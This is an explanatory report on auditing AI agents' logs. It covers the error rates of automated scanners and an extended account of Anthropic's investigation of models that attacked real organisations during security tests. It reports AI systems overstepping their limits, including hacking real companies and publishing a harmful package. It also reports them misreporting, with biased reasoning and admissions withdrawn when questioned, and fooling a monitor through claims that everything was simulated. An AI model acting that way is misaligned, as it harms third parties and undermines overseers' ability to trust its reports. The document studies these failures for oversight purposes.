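The models missed only one or two of the 25 faulty tasks, but roughly a third of their flags were wrong. They are accurate enough to choose which tasks a person should check, but not to produce a final count, because GPT-5 alone would have declared 70% of the tasks faulty. The recall figures may also be slightly too high, because Kirgis and colleagues made their own labels after seeing the models' results and may have been less likely to notice a fault that both models had missed.

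Human labels aren't perfect either. The two human teams agreed on 41 of the 50 tasks, compared with about 25 expected by chance. Claude Sonnet 4.5 agreed with Kirgis and colleagues on 40, almost as many as the Amazon team did. When people disagree this often, a scanner's score depends partly on whose labels it is compared with.

Reviewers find it much easier to agree on whether a problem was resolved than on what caused it. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, had a model search 20,574 real programming sessions for moments when a developer objected to something the agent had done. Two researchers then separately labelled a sample of these moments. They agreed 92% of the time on whether the problem was resolved, but only 65% of the time on its cause. The model matched their final labels 96% of the time on resolution and 72% of the time on cause. The shop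 would likewise get more dependable answers by asking which rule the agent read than by asking why it made a mistake.

Measuring recall requires people to label some runs that the scanner didn't flag. When real cases are too rare for that, researchers can plant faults in good runs and see how many the scanner finds. But planted faults can make a scanner look better than it is, as Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, shows with a simulated support desk. When a model saw only the customer's request and the agent's final reply, it flagged between 34% and 76% of the runs with four kinds of fault. These faults hadn't changed the reply, so the model was reading exactly the same text as in the matching clean runs, and it flagged those just as often. The useful measure is therefore the difference between the two rates:

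discrimination = flag rate on faulty runs − flag rate on the matching clean runs

In this case the difference was zero, so the model hadn't detected any of the faults.

The wording of the question also mattered. When the model saw every step and was told to check each one, it flagged all the faults of these four kinds and none of the 100 clean runs. When it saw every step but had to judge only the reply, its discrimination on faults that left the reply unchanged fell from 1.00 to 0.69. Runs from a simulated desk, with one planted fault each, are easier to read than a real log, but the shop could easily have the same problem. A model asked whether "refunded under policy" was a suitable reply to the customer might say yes, even if it could see the whole kettle trace.

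Tang and colleagues found a similar effect in their own instructions. A second model pass checked the first one's findings, using definitions of eight kinds of invalid claim. When the team removed the definitions, the share of findings accepted rose from 56% to 74%. They read 30 of the additional findings, and 27 were false.

A reasonable test for the shop would start with two supervisors separately labelling the same runs, including some the scanner didn't flag. They should discuss their disagreements and clarify the definition, then test the final scanner on labelled runs they have set aside. They should repeat the test whenever someone changes the model or the wording, because Dubois and colleagues warn that different models may respond differently to the same instructions.

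### Finding the step where a run went wrong

A scanner can correctly report that a run contains a mistake without finding where it is. TRAIL, published in 2025, was an early test of whether models can locate mistakes. *Holistic Evaluation and Failure Diagnosis of AI Agents* (2026) describes it as 148 traces in which people marked 841 errors. TRAIL's location score is the share of a model's reported errors that match the marked ones, so it doesn't penalise missed errors. The traces average nearly six errors each, but a model could report one obvious error in each and get a perfect location score.

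*Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) tested whether GPT-4o could find the error in 143 of these traces, which had about 32 steps each. GPT-4o came within two steps of the error in 18% of the traces but never chose the exact step. Always choosing the middle step would have been right in 10% of the information-search traces and 3% of the programming ones. GPT-4o is an old model, so these results are weak evidence of what current models can do.

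*CatchBench* (2026) tested how well eight model readers found errors in 126 cases. One of the most advanced models came first, but the eight results were too close for the ranking to mean much.

A high score for locating errors can also be misleading if the errors tend to occur in the same place. *OpenDiscoveryTrace* (2026) covers 116 runs of AI systems doing scientific work, each with at least one error. In 68.1% of them, the first error was in the first tool call, partly because of how the harness started each run. A program that always answered "the first tool call" would therefore score 68.1% without reading anything, compared with about 7% for random guessing. Teams testing how well a model locates errors should compare its score with those of simple guesses like these.

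Kirgis and colleagues argue that a model can read traces well even if it is an unreliable agent, because looking for one behaviour is much easier than carrying out a long task. This is convincing for questions about whether something happened, but finding the origin of a mistake is harder. In the kettle run, the payment at step 8 looks like the error, but the problem began with the memory entry at step 6. Wang and colleagues found no benchmark in their catalogue that tests the whole chain from evidence to action. Until there is one, a supervisor should treat the step a model identifies as a place to start reading.

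### A hundred cases in a million runs

A scanner that does well in testing can produce mostly false alarms in a real log. Suppose a company has a million runs, 100 of which contain a particular problem. Its scanner catches 95% of them and wrongly flags 1% of the other runs:

correct flags = 0.95 × 100 = 95

false flags = 0.01 × 999,900 = 9,999

precision = 95 / (95 + 9,999) = 0.94%

Fewer than one flag in 100 is real. At five minutes each, a person would need about 840 hours to read them all.

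The company could easily miss this during testing. On a test set of 200 bad runs and 200 clean ones, the same scanner would flag 190 of the bad runs and two of the clean ones, for a precision of 99%. According to Meridian Labs' *Workflow*, Scout's summary reports balanced accuracy, the average of a scanner's success rates on bad runs and on clean ones. This scanner would score 97% in both the test and the full log, so the summary wouldn't reveal the problem either.

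For half of the flags to be real, the scanner could wrongly flag only about one clean run in 10,500. A small test can't show that it is this accurate. Mohammadi's model flagged none of 100 clean runs, but its false-alarm rate could still be as high as 3.6%, or 36,000 false flags in a million clean runs. The company can get a better estimate by running the scanner on the first 10,000 runs of its own log. Since nearly all of them are clean, the share it flags will be close to its false-alarm rate.

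A second check can then remove most of the false flags. It can be slower and more expensive than the first because it reads only about 1% of the log. Suppose it keeps 90% of the real cases and 2% of the false flags:

| Stage | Real cases | False alarms or clean runs | Share that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole log | 100 | 999,900 | 0.01% |
| After the scanner | 95 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| After the second check | About 86 | About 200 | 30% |

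A person can read the remaining 286 runs in about 24 hours. In return, the company misses about 14 real cases instead of five.

The second check helps only if it doesn't repeat the first one's mistakes. If it kept 20% of the false flags instead of 2%, about 2,000 of them would remain, and only 4% of the remaining flags would be real. Running the same model again with the same question is therefore a poor second check. It would be better to ask a narrower question or use evidence the first scanner didn't have, such as the payment system's records.

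In Tang and colleagues' study, the first pass produced 29,896 findings, and a second check kept 16,118 of them, or 54%. Two experts read 200 of the kept findings and judged 93% genuine. More than a third of the rejected findings were claims that the agent hadn't done something that it might have done outside the recorded conversation. Problems were common in these sessions, so the same method would have much lower precision in a search for something rare.

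Some rare problems can be found without a model. The kettle shop, for example, can query its event records for every refund that exceeded the limit without approval. For rare and obvious incidents, such as an agent deleting a database, Kirgis and colleagues advise designing the scanner to miss as little as possible, because a person can quickly confirm or dismiss each flag. That advice works less well for misleading replies to customers, which can look much like ordinary replies and would produce far more false alarms.

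### What an empty result means

A scanner's misses usually aren't independent. One that looks for the word "refund", for example, will miss every payment that the agent calls a "goodwill credit". If misses were independent, an empty result from a search of the whole log would be strong evidence that the problem is absent or extremely rare, because a scanner with 95% recall would have only a 0.25% chance (0.05²) of missing both of two real cases.

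The search also can't find problems in runs that were left out of it. Dubois and colleagues removed unfinished runs, which made sense for checking a test score. If the shop did the same, it would exclude any run that crashed just after making a payment. Tang and colleagues counted only problems that a developer had objected to in the conversation, and a search like that would miss the kettle refund because the customer was happy. They also shortened the agent's longer messages to fit the model's input, cutting them to 500 characters each in very long sessions.

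Even a search as large as Anthropic's, which covered 481 million transcripts, can't find activity that was never recorded. For one investigation, METR (2026), a research group that evaluates AI systems, had about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files, but it reported that a small fraction of the relevant activity was in neither collection.

When a search finds nothing, the report should therefore include which runs were searched, what was left out and the scanner's results on known cases. For the shop, it might read: "We found no unapproved refunds above the limit in 205 completed runs from November. We did not search four runs that crashed. In testing, the scanner found 19 of 20 planted cases." Readers can then see that the next step is to check the payment system for refunds from those four runs.

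## Working out what happened after an incident

After a scanner or a complaint identifies a bad run, investigators have to work out why it happened. Anthropic had to do this in 2026, when it discovered that several of its models had broken into real organisations' computers during security tests. It published an explanation a week after it began investigating, and withdrew part of that explanation six weeks later. It also described the methods that led to the withdrawal, so the case is one of the fullest public examples of learning from agents' records.

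### Four incidents in seven runs

All four incidents happened during capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a made-up company's computers and find a hidden piece of text. The same outside firm, Irregular, had built all the exercises. The instructions told each model that it had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open. They also set no limits on where the model could search. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes what followed:

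| Model | Runs | What it did | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | 1 | Cut off its own target by accident, then got into a third party's system | It used up its token budget |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 4 | Attacked a real company with nearly the same name as the made-up one | In the run studied most closely, the company's system stopped responding |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 1 | Published a harmful package in a public software library, and 15 outside systems installed it | The session timed out |
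| Internal research model | 1 | Lost its target, searched for it online and got into an unrelated company's system | It recognised a real company and stopped |

Each run took between 10 and 34 hours of active work, and the Mythos 5 trace alone contains about 1,880 actions. The two organisations that Anthropic had managed to contact by the end of July hadn't noticed anything. With no complaint coming from outside, Anthropic depended on its own records to find the problem.

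### The runs that the first search left out

On July 21, OpenAI announced that its models had escaped from a test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. This disclosure led Anthropic to start reviewing its own records on July 23. Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity tests the same day and had found three incidents by July 24. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the review covered 141,006 runs, and the three incidents involved six of them.

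The July search covered runs in which Anthropic believed the model could have reached the internet. To save time, the company had relied on an AI agent to search, and the agent missed a set of runs that also had internet access. Anthropic found these runs in August while assembling transcripts for METR, and scanning them revealed the fourth incident. That incident's run dated from January, although the July report had dated the earliest incidents to April.

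A better scanner wouldn't have helped, because the January run wasn't among the 141,006 runs it would have read. The choice of runs was also risky because it depended on the company's beliefs about which tests could reach the internet, and the incidents had happened because people were wrong about that. It would have been safer to start with a list of every test run, taken from a source that didn't depend on those beliefs, such as billing records. METR also had incomplete data when it investigated the OpenAI incident. It noted this in one report, and OpenAI then supplied a fuller set of transcripts.

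After finding the fourth incident, Anthropic searched roughly 481 million transcripts, including tests unrelated to security, training tasks and the logs of agents that worked under other agents. It first filtered for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, which left 9.2 million transcripts (1.9%). Claude then reviewed those and found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity.

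The search found all four known cases, which is encouraging, but four is a small sample. A search that caught only half of such incidents would still find all four about 6% of the time (0.5⁴), and the people who designed this search already knew what the four cases looked like.

Anthropic also ran one of its existing monitors, itself a Claude model, over the Mythos 5 trace. The monitor flagged only about 1% of the actions, because it accepted the agent's written claims that everything was simulated. When Anthropic removed the reasoning text and left the actions and results, the monitor flagged about 50%. Anthropic doesn't say whether the second stage of its large search read the reasoning text. Anyone running a similar search should have the scanner read each trace at least once with that text removed.

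### How the explanation changed

In July Anthropic said the incidents happened mainly because the models misunderstood their environment. They had been told in their instructions that they were offline, so they took the real systems they found for part of the exercise. The company judged this "closer to a harness and operational failure" than a failure of alignment, the match between a model's behaviour and its developers' intentions. Its main evidence was the models' reasoning text, in which they regularly described the internet as a simulation. It was also somewhat encouraged that its newest model had stopped by itself after recognising a real target.

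At the end of August Anthropic added two faults in the models themselves, but listed questions it still couldn't answer, such as whether the models had knowingly disregarded signs that their surroundings were real. The September assessment was firmer, concluding that the models had shown biased reasoning, meaning they interpreted evidence in ways that favoured carrying on, and recklessness, meaning they kept pursuing the task even when this could cause harm. Anthropic wrote that in its July account of what Claude believed, "we should have avoided making such strong claims" when the only evidence was what Claude said it believed.

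This revision left most of the July report's facts unchanged, including which models had reached which systems. But later versions can also introduce errors. The September assessment first stated that the harmful package had been available for about 90 minutes and that the internal research model had entered several neighbouring systems. A day later, Anthropic corrected the time to less than an hour and the number of systems to one. The July report's "roughly one hour" had been closer than 90 minutes. Investigators should keep every dated version of their findings and record the evidence for each figure.

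### Reading the text and questioning the model

Anthropic relied mainly on close reading in September, as it had in July, but this time the investigators followed the order of the model's reasoning and counted how it treated the evidence. In its reasoning text, Mythos 5 described incoming results as part of the simulation in 72% of cases. In 27%, it did not address whether they were simulated or real. It clearly described them as signs of the real internet in only three cases, about 1%.

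One of the three shows why the order matters. At action 81, the model noted that a website's protection against automated sign-ups looked like the real internet. At action 82, it wrote that publishing its package in the real library would be a real attack and not acceptable. It then decided it was fairly confident that the internet was simulated. In five other places, it responded to signs that its environment was real by noting that its next step would work either way. None of those five steps was harmful, so they are weaker evidence of indifference than they first appear.

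Anthropic acknowledges that reasoning text is incomplete, so reading Mythos 5's could show that the right question came up and was dropped, but not why.

The investigators also questioned the models by cutting a trace at a chosen point, inserting a question from a person and collecting the model's replies. Shortly after Mythos 5 had committed to its plan, up to about 88% of its replies acknowledged that its actions might affect real systems. By action 250, this had fallen to about 15%. Replies also depended on who would supposedly read them. The model acknowledged possible harm in 13% of ordinary replies and in 27% when the investigators described the question as a private note. When the model had admitted some chance of harm and the investigators asked why it was continuing, it took the admission back in 56% of cases and stopped or limited its actions in 7%.

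In 89% of replies, Opus 4.7 said that its target was a real operating company, and in 75% it said it had permission to access the system. When the investigators then asked who had granted the permission and whether it covered a real company's live system, the model conceded every time that it did not cover such a system.

Anthropic warns that small changes in the wording of a question changed the answers, and some of these questions nearly supplied the answer. For instance, all of the internal research model's replies contained at least a partial admission of biased reasoning, but the question in the published example had already described the bias. The contradictions between replies are more informative than the admissions, because at least one of two contradictory answers can't be an honest report.

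The answers also changed abruptly at the two points where the harness had shortened Mythos 5's history. The share acknowledging real-world effects fell to nearly zero after the first and rose to about 40% after the second. An investigator without a record of those points would see the answers change for no apparent reason.

### The same results without their context

The investigators tested whether Mythos 5 could recognise the evidence by showing each tool result from the trace to a separate copy of the model, without the preceding context. The copy judged whether the result came from a real or simulated system.

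| Model | Called real during the run | Called real when shown alone |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 1% | 79% |
| Internal research model, while it was deciding whether the internet was real | 31% | 66% |

The gap suggests that Mythos 5 could read the evidence correctly and that something in its context led it to a different reading. Results that it didn't clearly classify during the run don't explain the gap, because even among those it did, it labeled only about 1.5% as real.

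But besides the model's own earlier reasoning, the context included the false instruction that there was no internet access, which was a fair reason to expect a simulation. The comparison can't separate the effect of that instruction from the effect of a model justifying its own plan. Showing the copy the instruction and one result, but none of the earlier reasoning, would help separate them.

Anthropic also points out that the two rows aren't directly comparable, because the second covers only a period in which the model was debating the question. Models did most of the classifying throughout the investigation, and people couldn't check every label, so Anthropic has more confidence in differences between conditions than in any single percentage. The gap in the first row is large enough that it would remain even if a fair number of labels were wrong.

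### Rerunning from a chosen point

A rerun can test an explanation directly. The investigators rebuilt the model's input up to a chosen step, changed one thing in it and had the model continue from there many times. Removing a memory entry to test its influence works the same way, but a rerun can change any part of a trace. When the model had to take several steps, another Claude model simulated the tool results, so nothing reached a real system.

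Reruns could test the July explanation. If Mythos 5 had carried on because it thought the internet was simulated, it should have stopped when given clearer signs that the internet was real.

| Model | What the investigators changed | What the model did |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Added signs that the system was real | Wrote that it might be real in 88% of reruns, up from about 11%, but still acted outside the exercise in about 45%, roughly as before |
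| Mythos 5 | Added a plain statement that the system was on the public internet | Never used its original route, though in 22% of reruns it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing |
| Opus 4.7 | Added a record showing that the company had existed for years | Acted on the target in 67% of reruns, compared with 69% before |
| Opus 4.7 | Added a notice that access was not permitted | Acted on the target in 23% of reruns, nearly always by only reading data |
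| Internal research model | Replaced the real company's name with an invented one | Stopped within ten actions in 0% of reruns, compared with 5.5% before |

The prediction failed for Mythos 5, because the added signs changed what it wrote about its surroundings but not what it did. It stopped only after an unmistakable statement, so the mistaken belief didn't fully explain its behaviour. Opus 4.7 had already identified its target as real, so more proof of that didn't change its behaviour, but evidence about permission did. The two models had made different mistakes and would need different corrections, which searching their traces for the word "simulation" wouldn't have revealed.

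The last row undermines July's encouraging sign. The internal research model stopped in the original run, but when the investigators replayed that moment, it stopped within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. If each stretch of ten actions were a separate 5.5% chance, the model would have about even odds of stopping within 120 actions. If the model carried the same reasoning from one stretch to the next, it might never stop. Anthropic doesn't know which is closer to the truth. Either way, one good outcome in one trace is weak evidence of what the model would usually do.

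Reruns also revealed two conditions that the shop can act on. The first is how recently somebody has stated a limit. The investigators inserted a reminder to Mythos 5 that only the systems named in its task were in scope:

| Model turns between the reminder and the action | Reruns that stopped |
|---|---|
| 0 | 90% |
| 1 | 55% |
| 2 | 45% |
| 3 | 40% |
| No reminder | 0% |

A limit stated once at the start of a long run may therefore have little effect by the end. If the shop relies on its agent to follow the $50 limit, the harness should repeat the limit right before each payment.

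The second condition is whether the agent has a way to give up. The internal research model had gone online after its target shut down. Investigators reran the task from that point and gave the model a command for ending an impossible task, with no penalty for using it. It gave up within four turns in every rerun. The early version of Opus 4.6 had tried to give up eight times, but a fault in the harness prevented the command from working.

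Reruns have limits too. The invented tool results can't perfectly reproduce the original environment. The model also starts from a trace that may already be full of harmful actions, so it may continue a pattern that it wouldn't have started. Simulations of the whole task avoid the second problem, but the model may notice that they are fake. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of Anthropic's simulated exercises, and whenever it did, it had correctly described some part of the situation as fake.

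### Readings from inside the model

The remaining method is to interpret activations, the numbers a model computes internally as it processes text. Anthropic used two tools for this. One, a natural language autoencoder, turns activations into a paragraph of ordinary language. The other, the template lens, measures how closely an activation resembles the average activation that comes before a particular word.

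The autoencoder and the template lens both gave some support to the idea that Mythos 5 was less certain that its environment was simulated than its reasoning text suggested. That text explicitly called the environment simulated at 234 actions. At 44 of them (19%), the autoencoder's description indicated that the environment was real, although nothing in the surrounding text raised the possibility. The template lens found signs of words such as "perhaps" at 11.6% of positions in sentences about the simulation, compared with 8.2% in similar control text.

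These results are weak, and Anthropic treats them as inconclusive on their own. The autoencoder can produce false output, and the template lens scores only single words. Anthropic also gives no comparable figure for runs in which the environment really was simulated, so it's hard to know how many of the 44 descriptions were errors.

Even an accurate description can be ambiguous. In 4% of the replies in which Mythos 5 said its actions were harmless, the autoencoder repeatedly produced phrases such as "building a justification for continuing". These phrases might reveal a hidden motive, or they might just describe the text, since the model was writing an argument for continuing at the time.

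Anthropic says it trusts close reading and follow-up questions most, because researchers have the most experience interpreting them. But the reruns seem to be better evidence of whether a stated belief drove an action. Reading and questioning both rely on the model's own account, which was the weakness of the July explanation. A rerun measures what the model does when the evidence changes. Activation readings help researchers choose which reruns to try, but at present they shouldn't outweigh a clear result from a rerun.

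### Other explanations

The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* argues that the incidents were a problem in the supply chain for tests, not four separate model failures, because one partner had built all the environments. Anthropic agrees that proper isolation would have prevented the incidents. The lack of isolation explains how the models could reach real systems, but not why they kept going once they were online.

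The reruns suggest that the choice of model also mattered, even with the same history and open connection. Anthropic gave several models the Mythos 5 trace up to the decision to publish the package and let each take one turn. Mythos 5 held back in about 23% of reruns, while Sonnet 5 and Opus 5 held back every time. However, Opus 5 almost never held back at the corresponding point in the internal research model's trace.

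Anthropic also searched its training records for a cause and found no definitive one. Many of its training tasks take place in simulations, which may make a model too quick to conclude that it is in one. In about 0.025% of Mythos 5's training episodes, the model excused reckless or dishonest behaviour on the grounds that it was in a simulation.

A training decision probably contributed. Anthropic had trained two versions of Mythos 5, one of them with tasks that rewarded the model for stopping at a legitimate obstacle. It released the other version, partly because employees found it much more usable, and now considers leaving those tasks out a mistake. In a later experiment, a version trained with more of these tasks had a median score of 2 for biased reasoning, compared with 4 for the released model, on a scale where 1 is best. The experiment used simulated scenarios and a model as the grader,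 so it supports the view that leaving the tasks out was one cause among several.

### What outsiders can check

In September Anthropic announced an agreement for METR to investigate all four incidents independently. The agreement gives METR access to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and allows employees to share confidential information. Its initial term is eight weeks, with an option to extend. As of November 23, METR's list of updates contained no report on the four incidents. The list is incomplete, since it omits METR's investigation of the OpenAI incident. Still, no independent findings appear to be public yet, so the conclusions above are Anthropic's account of its own models.

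Anthropic has published the Mythos 5 trace with light redactions, so outsiders can check the close reading of the most serious case. It withheld the traces from the other cases to protect the affected organisations. Outsiders can't repeat the search of 481 million transcripts from what Anthropic has published.

An outside review should state both what the reviewers saw and what they were free to publish, since the two can differ. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators saw a great deal of confidential material, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative. METR was allowed to disclose this and listed what it could and couldn't discuss. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) had no redactions, but its only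 evidence was Anthropic's own report.

Two investigators can also disagree about the same incident, which shows readers where the evidence is thin. In a separate case, Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions in nine of UK AISI's 43 test runs, this time with internet access that the testers had deliberately provided. Anthropic published *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) alongside an independent report from UK AISI. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the two organisations disagree about whether newer models behaved better because their training had improved or because they realised they were in a test. A reader with only one report might have taken its explanation as settled.

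### A procedure for the next incident

Suppose the shop discovers the $80 kettle refund in November. A supervisor's first impulse will probably be to correct the $100 memory entry, but that would change the evidence. The shop can stop further harm by making the payment tool refuse refunds above $50 without approval, then investigate in this order:

1. **Preserve the record.** Copy the traces, the whole memory, the policy page's history and the versions of the model and harness, and suspend routine deletion. Xiyue (2026), in *The First 72 Hours After a Frontier-AI Incident*, an early proposal for handling incidents at AI companies, gives the first six hours to this and advises investigators to "preserve before interpreting".
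2. **List every source.** Start from the payment system's list of refunds, not the agent's log. Include crashed runs, test runs and any older version of the agent, and write down anything that nobody could obtain.
3. **Build a timeline.** Give each event its time and source. Include what people did as well, such as when the shop changed the policy and when someone first noticed the refund. The gap between the policy change in July and the refund in October would show how long the old rule had been a danger.
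4. **Separate observation from explanation.** "Step 7 states that $80 is within the limit" is an observation. "The agent didn't know that the limit had changed" is an explanation, and it needs its own evidence.
5. **Test rival explanations.** Write down what each one predicts before running anything. The influence test covers the old memory entry. If the real cause is that the agent's directions put too much emphasis on closing cases quickly, the unapproved payments should continue without the entry and fall when someone changes the directions. Both may turn out to matter.
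6. **Publish what others can check.** State which runs the search covered, what it left out, how the tests worked and which conclusions are still uncertain. Date every correction and leave the old version available.

The shop will usually have to keep customers' messages and photographs private in the sixth step. It can send hashes of the withheld files to its outside accountant on the first day, so that an independent investigator who later gets access to the files can check whether they have changed.

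The shop may also have to tell affected people before it knows the cause. Four days after starting its review, Anthropic notified Irregular and the three organisations it had identified by then. Its explanation was still wrong, but the notice didn't depend on it because the organisations mainly needed to know that someone had got into their systems. In its first notice, the shop can likewise state what it has observed, what it has done to prevent more harm and when it expects to report again.

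## Testing whether inspection improves people's trust judgements

After the kettle investigation, the shop has a corrected memory and a refund screen that shows the old rule beside the current one. It doesn't yet know whether the screen will help, because supervisors might like it and read it faster but still accept the same bad refunds. To find out, the shop must ask supervisors to review refunds that somebody has already checked, some right and some wrong, and record which ones they accept.

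### What to measure

As an invented example, suppose a supervisor reviews 100 refunds with only the agent's closing summary, then another 100 of equal difficulty with an audit view. In each set, 80 refunds are correct and 20 are wrong.

| Measure | Summary | Audit view |
|---|---|---|
| Correct refunds accepted | 76 of 80 (95%) | 72 of 80 (90%) |
| Wrong refunds rejected | 8 of 20 (40%) | 14 of 20 (70%) |
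| Overall accuracy | 84% | 86% |
| Acceptance gap (correct refunds accepted minus wrong refunds accepted) | 95% − 60% = 35 points | 90% − 30% = 60 points |

The audit view raises the share of errors caught from 40% to 70%, but overall accuracy rises by only two points. Correct refunds outnumber wrong ones by four to one, so a small increase in needless rejections cancels most of the gain. A supervisor who accepted every refund without reading would be right 80% of the time, so 84% accuracy is only four points better than not checking at all. The acceptance gap is more informative because it is zero for anyone who can't tell correct refunds from wrong ones, however many they accept.

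The audit view prevents six bad refunds and causes four extra needless rejections, so it pays off if a missed error costs more than two thirds as much as a needless rejection. It also takes time. If it adds a minute to each refund, the shop spends 100 minutes to catch six more errors, or about 17 minutes each. That is worthwhile for an $80 refund but might not be for a $5 one. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) notes that researchers have studied the rejection of correct output less than the acceptance of wrong output, though it can do as much harm, so the shop should report both kinds of mistake.

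The shop should also record how confident the supervisor is in each decision, and average the ratings separately for right and wrong decisions. A supervisor who feels unsure about the refunds she gets wrong can pass those to a colleague, while an equally accurate supervisor who feels just as sure about every refund wouldn't know which ones to pass on.

A rating of trust in the agent can't replace these measures. A display that persuaded the supervisor to accept all 100 refunds would probably raise her trust rating, even though she would catch no errors. A higher rating is an improvement only if she had been trusting the agent too little, which the rating doesn't show. Peng and Li suggest that displays such as AgentTrace can foster more calibrated trust, but confirming that would require counting right and wrong decisions.

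Studies of AI advice often measure reliance slightly differently. In *Adjust for Trust* (2025), people made their own decision before seeing the AI's. Overreliance was the share of wrong AI answers they switched to, and underreliance was the share of right ones they didn't switch to. This method counts only cases where the person and the AI disagreed at first. It suits a doctor reading a scan, but a supervisor reviewing a finished refund usually hasn't made her own decision beforehand, so it is better to count whether she accepts or rejects the refund.

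### What people missed with an ordinary trace

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues ran three studies of Magentic-UI at Microsoft Research, with 12 people in each. All the participants worked for a large technology company and had some experience with agents.

In the first study, they used the agent with its ordinary trace, which lists each action with a description and a screenshot, and includes occasional summaries. The table shows how often the person and the agent together got a wrong result.

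| Task | Wrong results |
|---|---|
| Put a pizza in an online shopping cart | 1 of 9 |
| Collect every tuna appetizer from a recipe site | 5 of 10 |
| Compare annual passes with daily tickets at an aquarium | 10 of 12 |

Only one pizza order was wrong. That participant had also asked for garlic puffs and fries, and believed a log that listed three items when the cart held two. In the aquarium task, the agent failed six times to find the price of a child's ticket and estimated it instead. Three participants noticed, but none of them found the right answer.

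Many participants looked at the final result and opened the trace only if something seemed odd. One saw that the agent was using an unofficial website for the ticket prices and decided to trust it anyway. The study tested only one display, so it can't show how many of these errors a better one would have prevented.

### Three ways to summarise a run

In the second study, the researchers made three summaries by hand and asked people whether an agent's finished answer was correct. Flowchart showed the agent's main actions in order. Citation gave the answer and a short justification, with phrases linked to screenshots. Specification listed the assumptions the agent had made and the requirements for the answer, with a tick beside each requirement the agent had met.

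| Design | Right about wrong answers | Right about correct answers | Average time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 391 seconds |
| Citation | 52% | 83% | 390 seconds |
| Specification | 65% | 100% | 525 seconds |

The differences are large, but the study can't show that the designs caused them. Each design came with its own three tasks, so Specification may have had the easier errors. The first column also rests on only 23 judgements per design, with scores of 9, 12 and 15 out of 23. People also took longer with Specification, and an extra two minutes on a task might help them catch more errors with any display.

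Participants' opinions were a poor guide to which display to build. They ranked the full Magentic-UI trace last of the four displays for general preference, but the eight who also ranked them for checking an answer put it first.

### Why a sensible process is weak evidence

When participants accepted a wrong answer, they often said that the agent's steps had seemed logical or that they would have done the same. Others said there was evidence for each part of the answer. But an agent can follow a good plan and still misread a number. Flowchart made such errors easy to overlook because it showed the plan clearly and left the details of each step in the screenshots.

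A short calculation shows how little a sensible process proves. Suppose 80% of an agent's answers are correct, and that the process looks sensible in 95% of the correct runs and 85% of the wrong ones. After seeing a sensible process, the chance that the answer is correct is

(0.80 × 0.95) ÷ (0.80 × 0.95 + 0.20 × 0.85) = 0.76 ÷ 0.93 ≈ 82%

The reader has learned almost nothing, since the chance was already 80%, but reading twelve careful steps feels like learning a lot. Evidence is useful when it usually differs between right and wrong runs. One example is a payment above the limit in force.

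Users still need to see the agent's process. Participants using Specification went back to the full trace eight times, compared with four times for Flowchart and twice for Citation, and some said that they couldn't follow a list of requirements without knowing what the agent had done. An unusual process can also alert users to errors. One participant caught an error by noticing that the agent had never checked whether a reviewer had a child, which the task required.

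### Faster checks and misplaced confidence

The third study tested a display that combined the requirements and assumptions with the full trace. Each requirement had a green tick if the agent had met it, a yellow question mark if that was unknown, or a red cross if the evidence contradicted it. Clicking one took the reader to the relevant text and screenshot. Twelve new participants judged four answers with this display and four with the ordinary trace. Half the answers in each set were wrong. The researchers balanced the order and the tasks, which fixed the main weakness of the second study.

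They report effect sizes as Hedges' g, the difference between two averages measured in standard deviations. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

| Measure | Ordinary trace | New display | g (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 72.9% | 77.1% | 0.18 (−0.52 to 0.94) |
| Time taken when catching an error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds | −0.65 (−1.54 to 0.12) |
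| Confidence when missing an error (1–7) | 3.64 | 4.82 | 0.85 (0.01 to 1.88) |
| Confidence when accepting a correct answer (1–7) | 5.05 | 4.71 | −0.23 (−0.84 to 0.35) |

People found errors about 40 seconds faster with the new display than with the ordinary trace, but they didn't find more of them. The published averages imply that participants caught 13 of the 24 errors with each display. Accuracy improved only because they wrongly rejected two correct answers with the ordinary trace and none with the new display.

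The change in confidence is more worrying. With the ordinary trace, people were 1.4 points less confident when they accepted a wrong answer than when they accepted a correct one, so their doubts were a useful signal. With the new display, they were slightly more confident when they accepted a wrong answer (4.82) than a correct one (4.71). A supervisor who referred only the cases she felt unsure about to someone else would have referred some of the errors with the ordinary trace, but her doubts would not have helped her identify them with the new display.

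The green ticks may be part of the reason. The researchers added them by hand, ticking a requirement whenever the agent's trace included a claim that the agent had met it, even if the claim was false. A reader could easily mistake the tick for an independent check. The shop's refund screen avoids this because its facts come from the policy and payment systems.

With 12 participants, the intervals are wide. The speed gain could be zero, and the rise in misplaced confidence could be close to zero. Participants could also use a browser freely, and many redid the task themselves, which may have reduced the difference between the two displays. Several said they wouldn't do this in everyday life. The speed gain is still plausible, because *HANSEL* also shortened the time people needed for tasks they got right.

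### Explanations that persuade

Researchers studying AI explanations found this problem well before agents were common. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, describe a 2021 experiment by Bansal and colleagues in which explanations made people agree with an AI more often whether or not it was right. Kim and colleagues found the same effect with language models in 2025, though showing sources made people rely less on wrong answers.

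Palod and colleagues then ran their own experiment with 125 people, all high-school graduates. Each judged eight answers to science and mathematics problems, four of them wrong, and earned 25 cents for every correct judgement. The problems came from an entrance exam for engineering colleges and were too hard for most participants, who had to rely on whatever accompanied the answer.

| Shown with the answer | Accepted correct answers | Accepted wrong answers | Acceptance gap |
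|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60% | 54% | 6 points |
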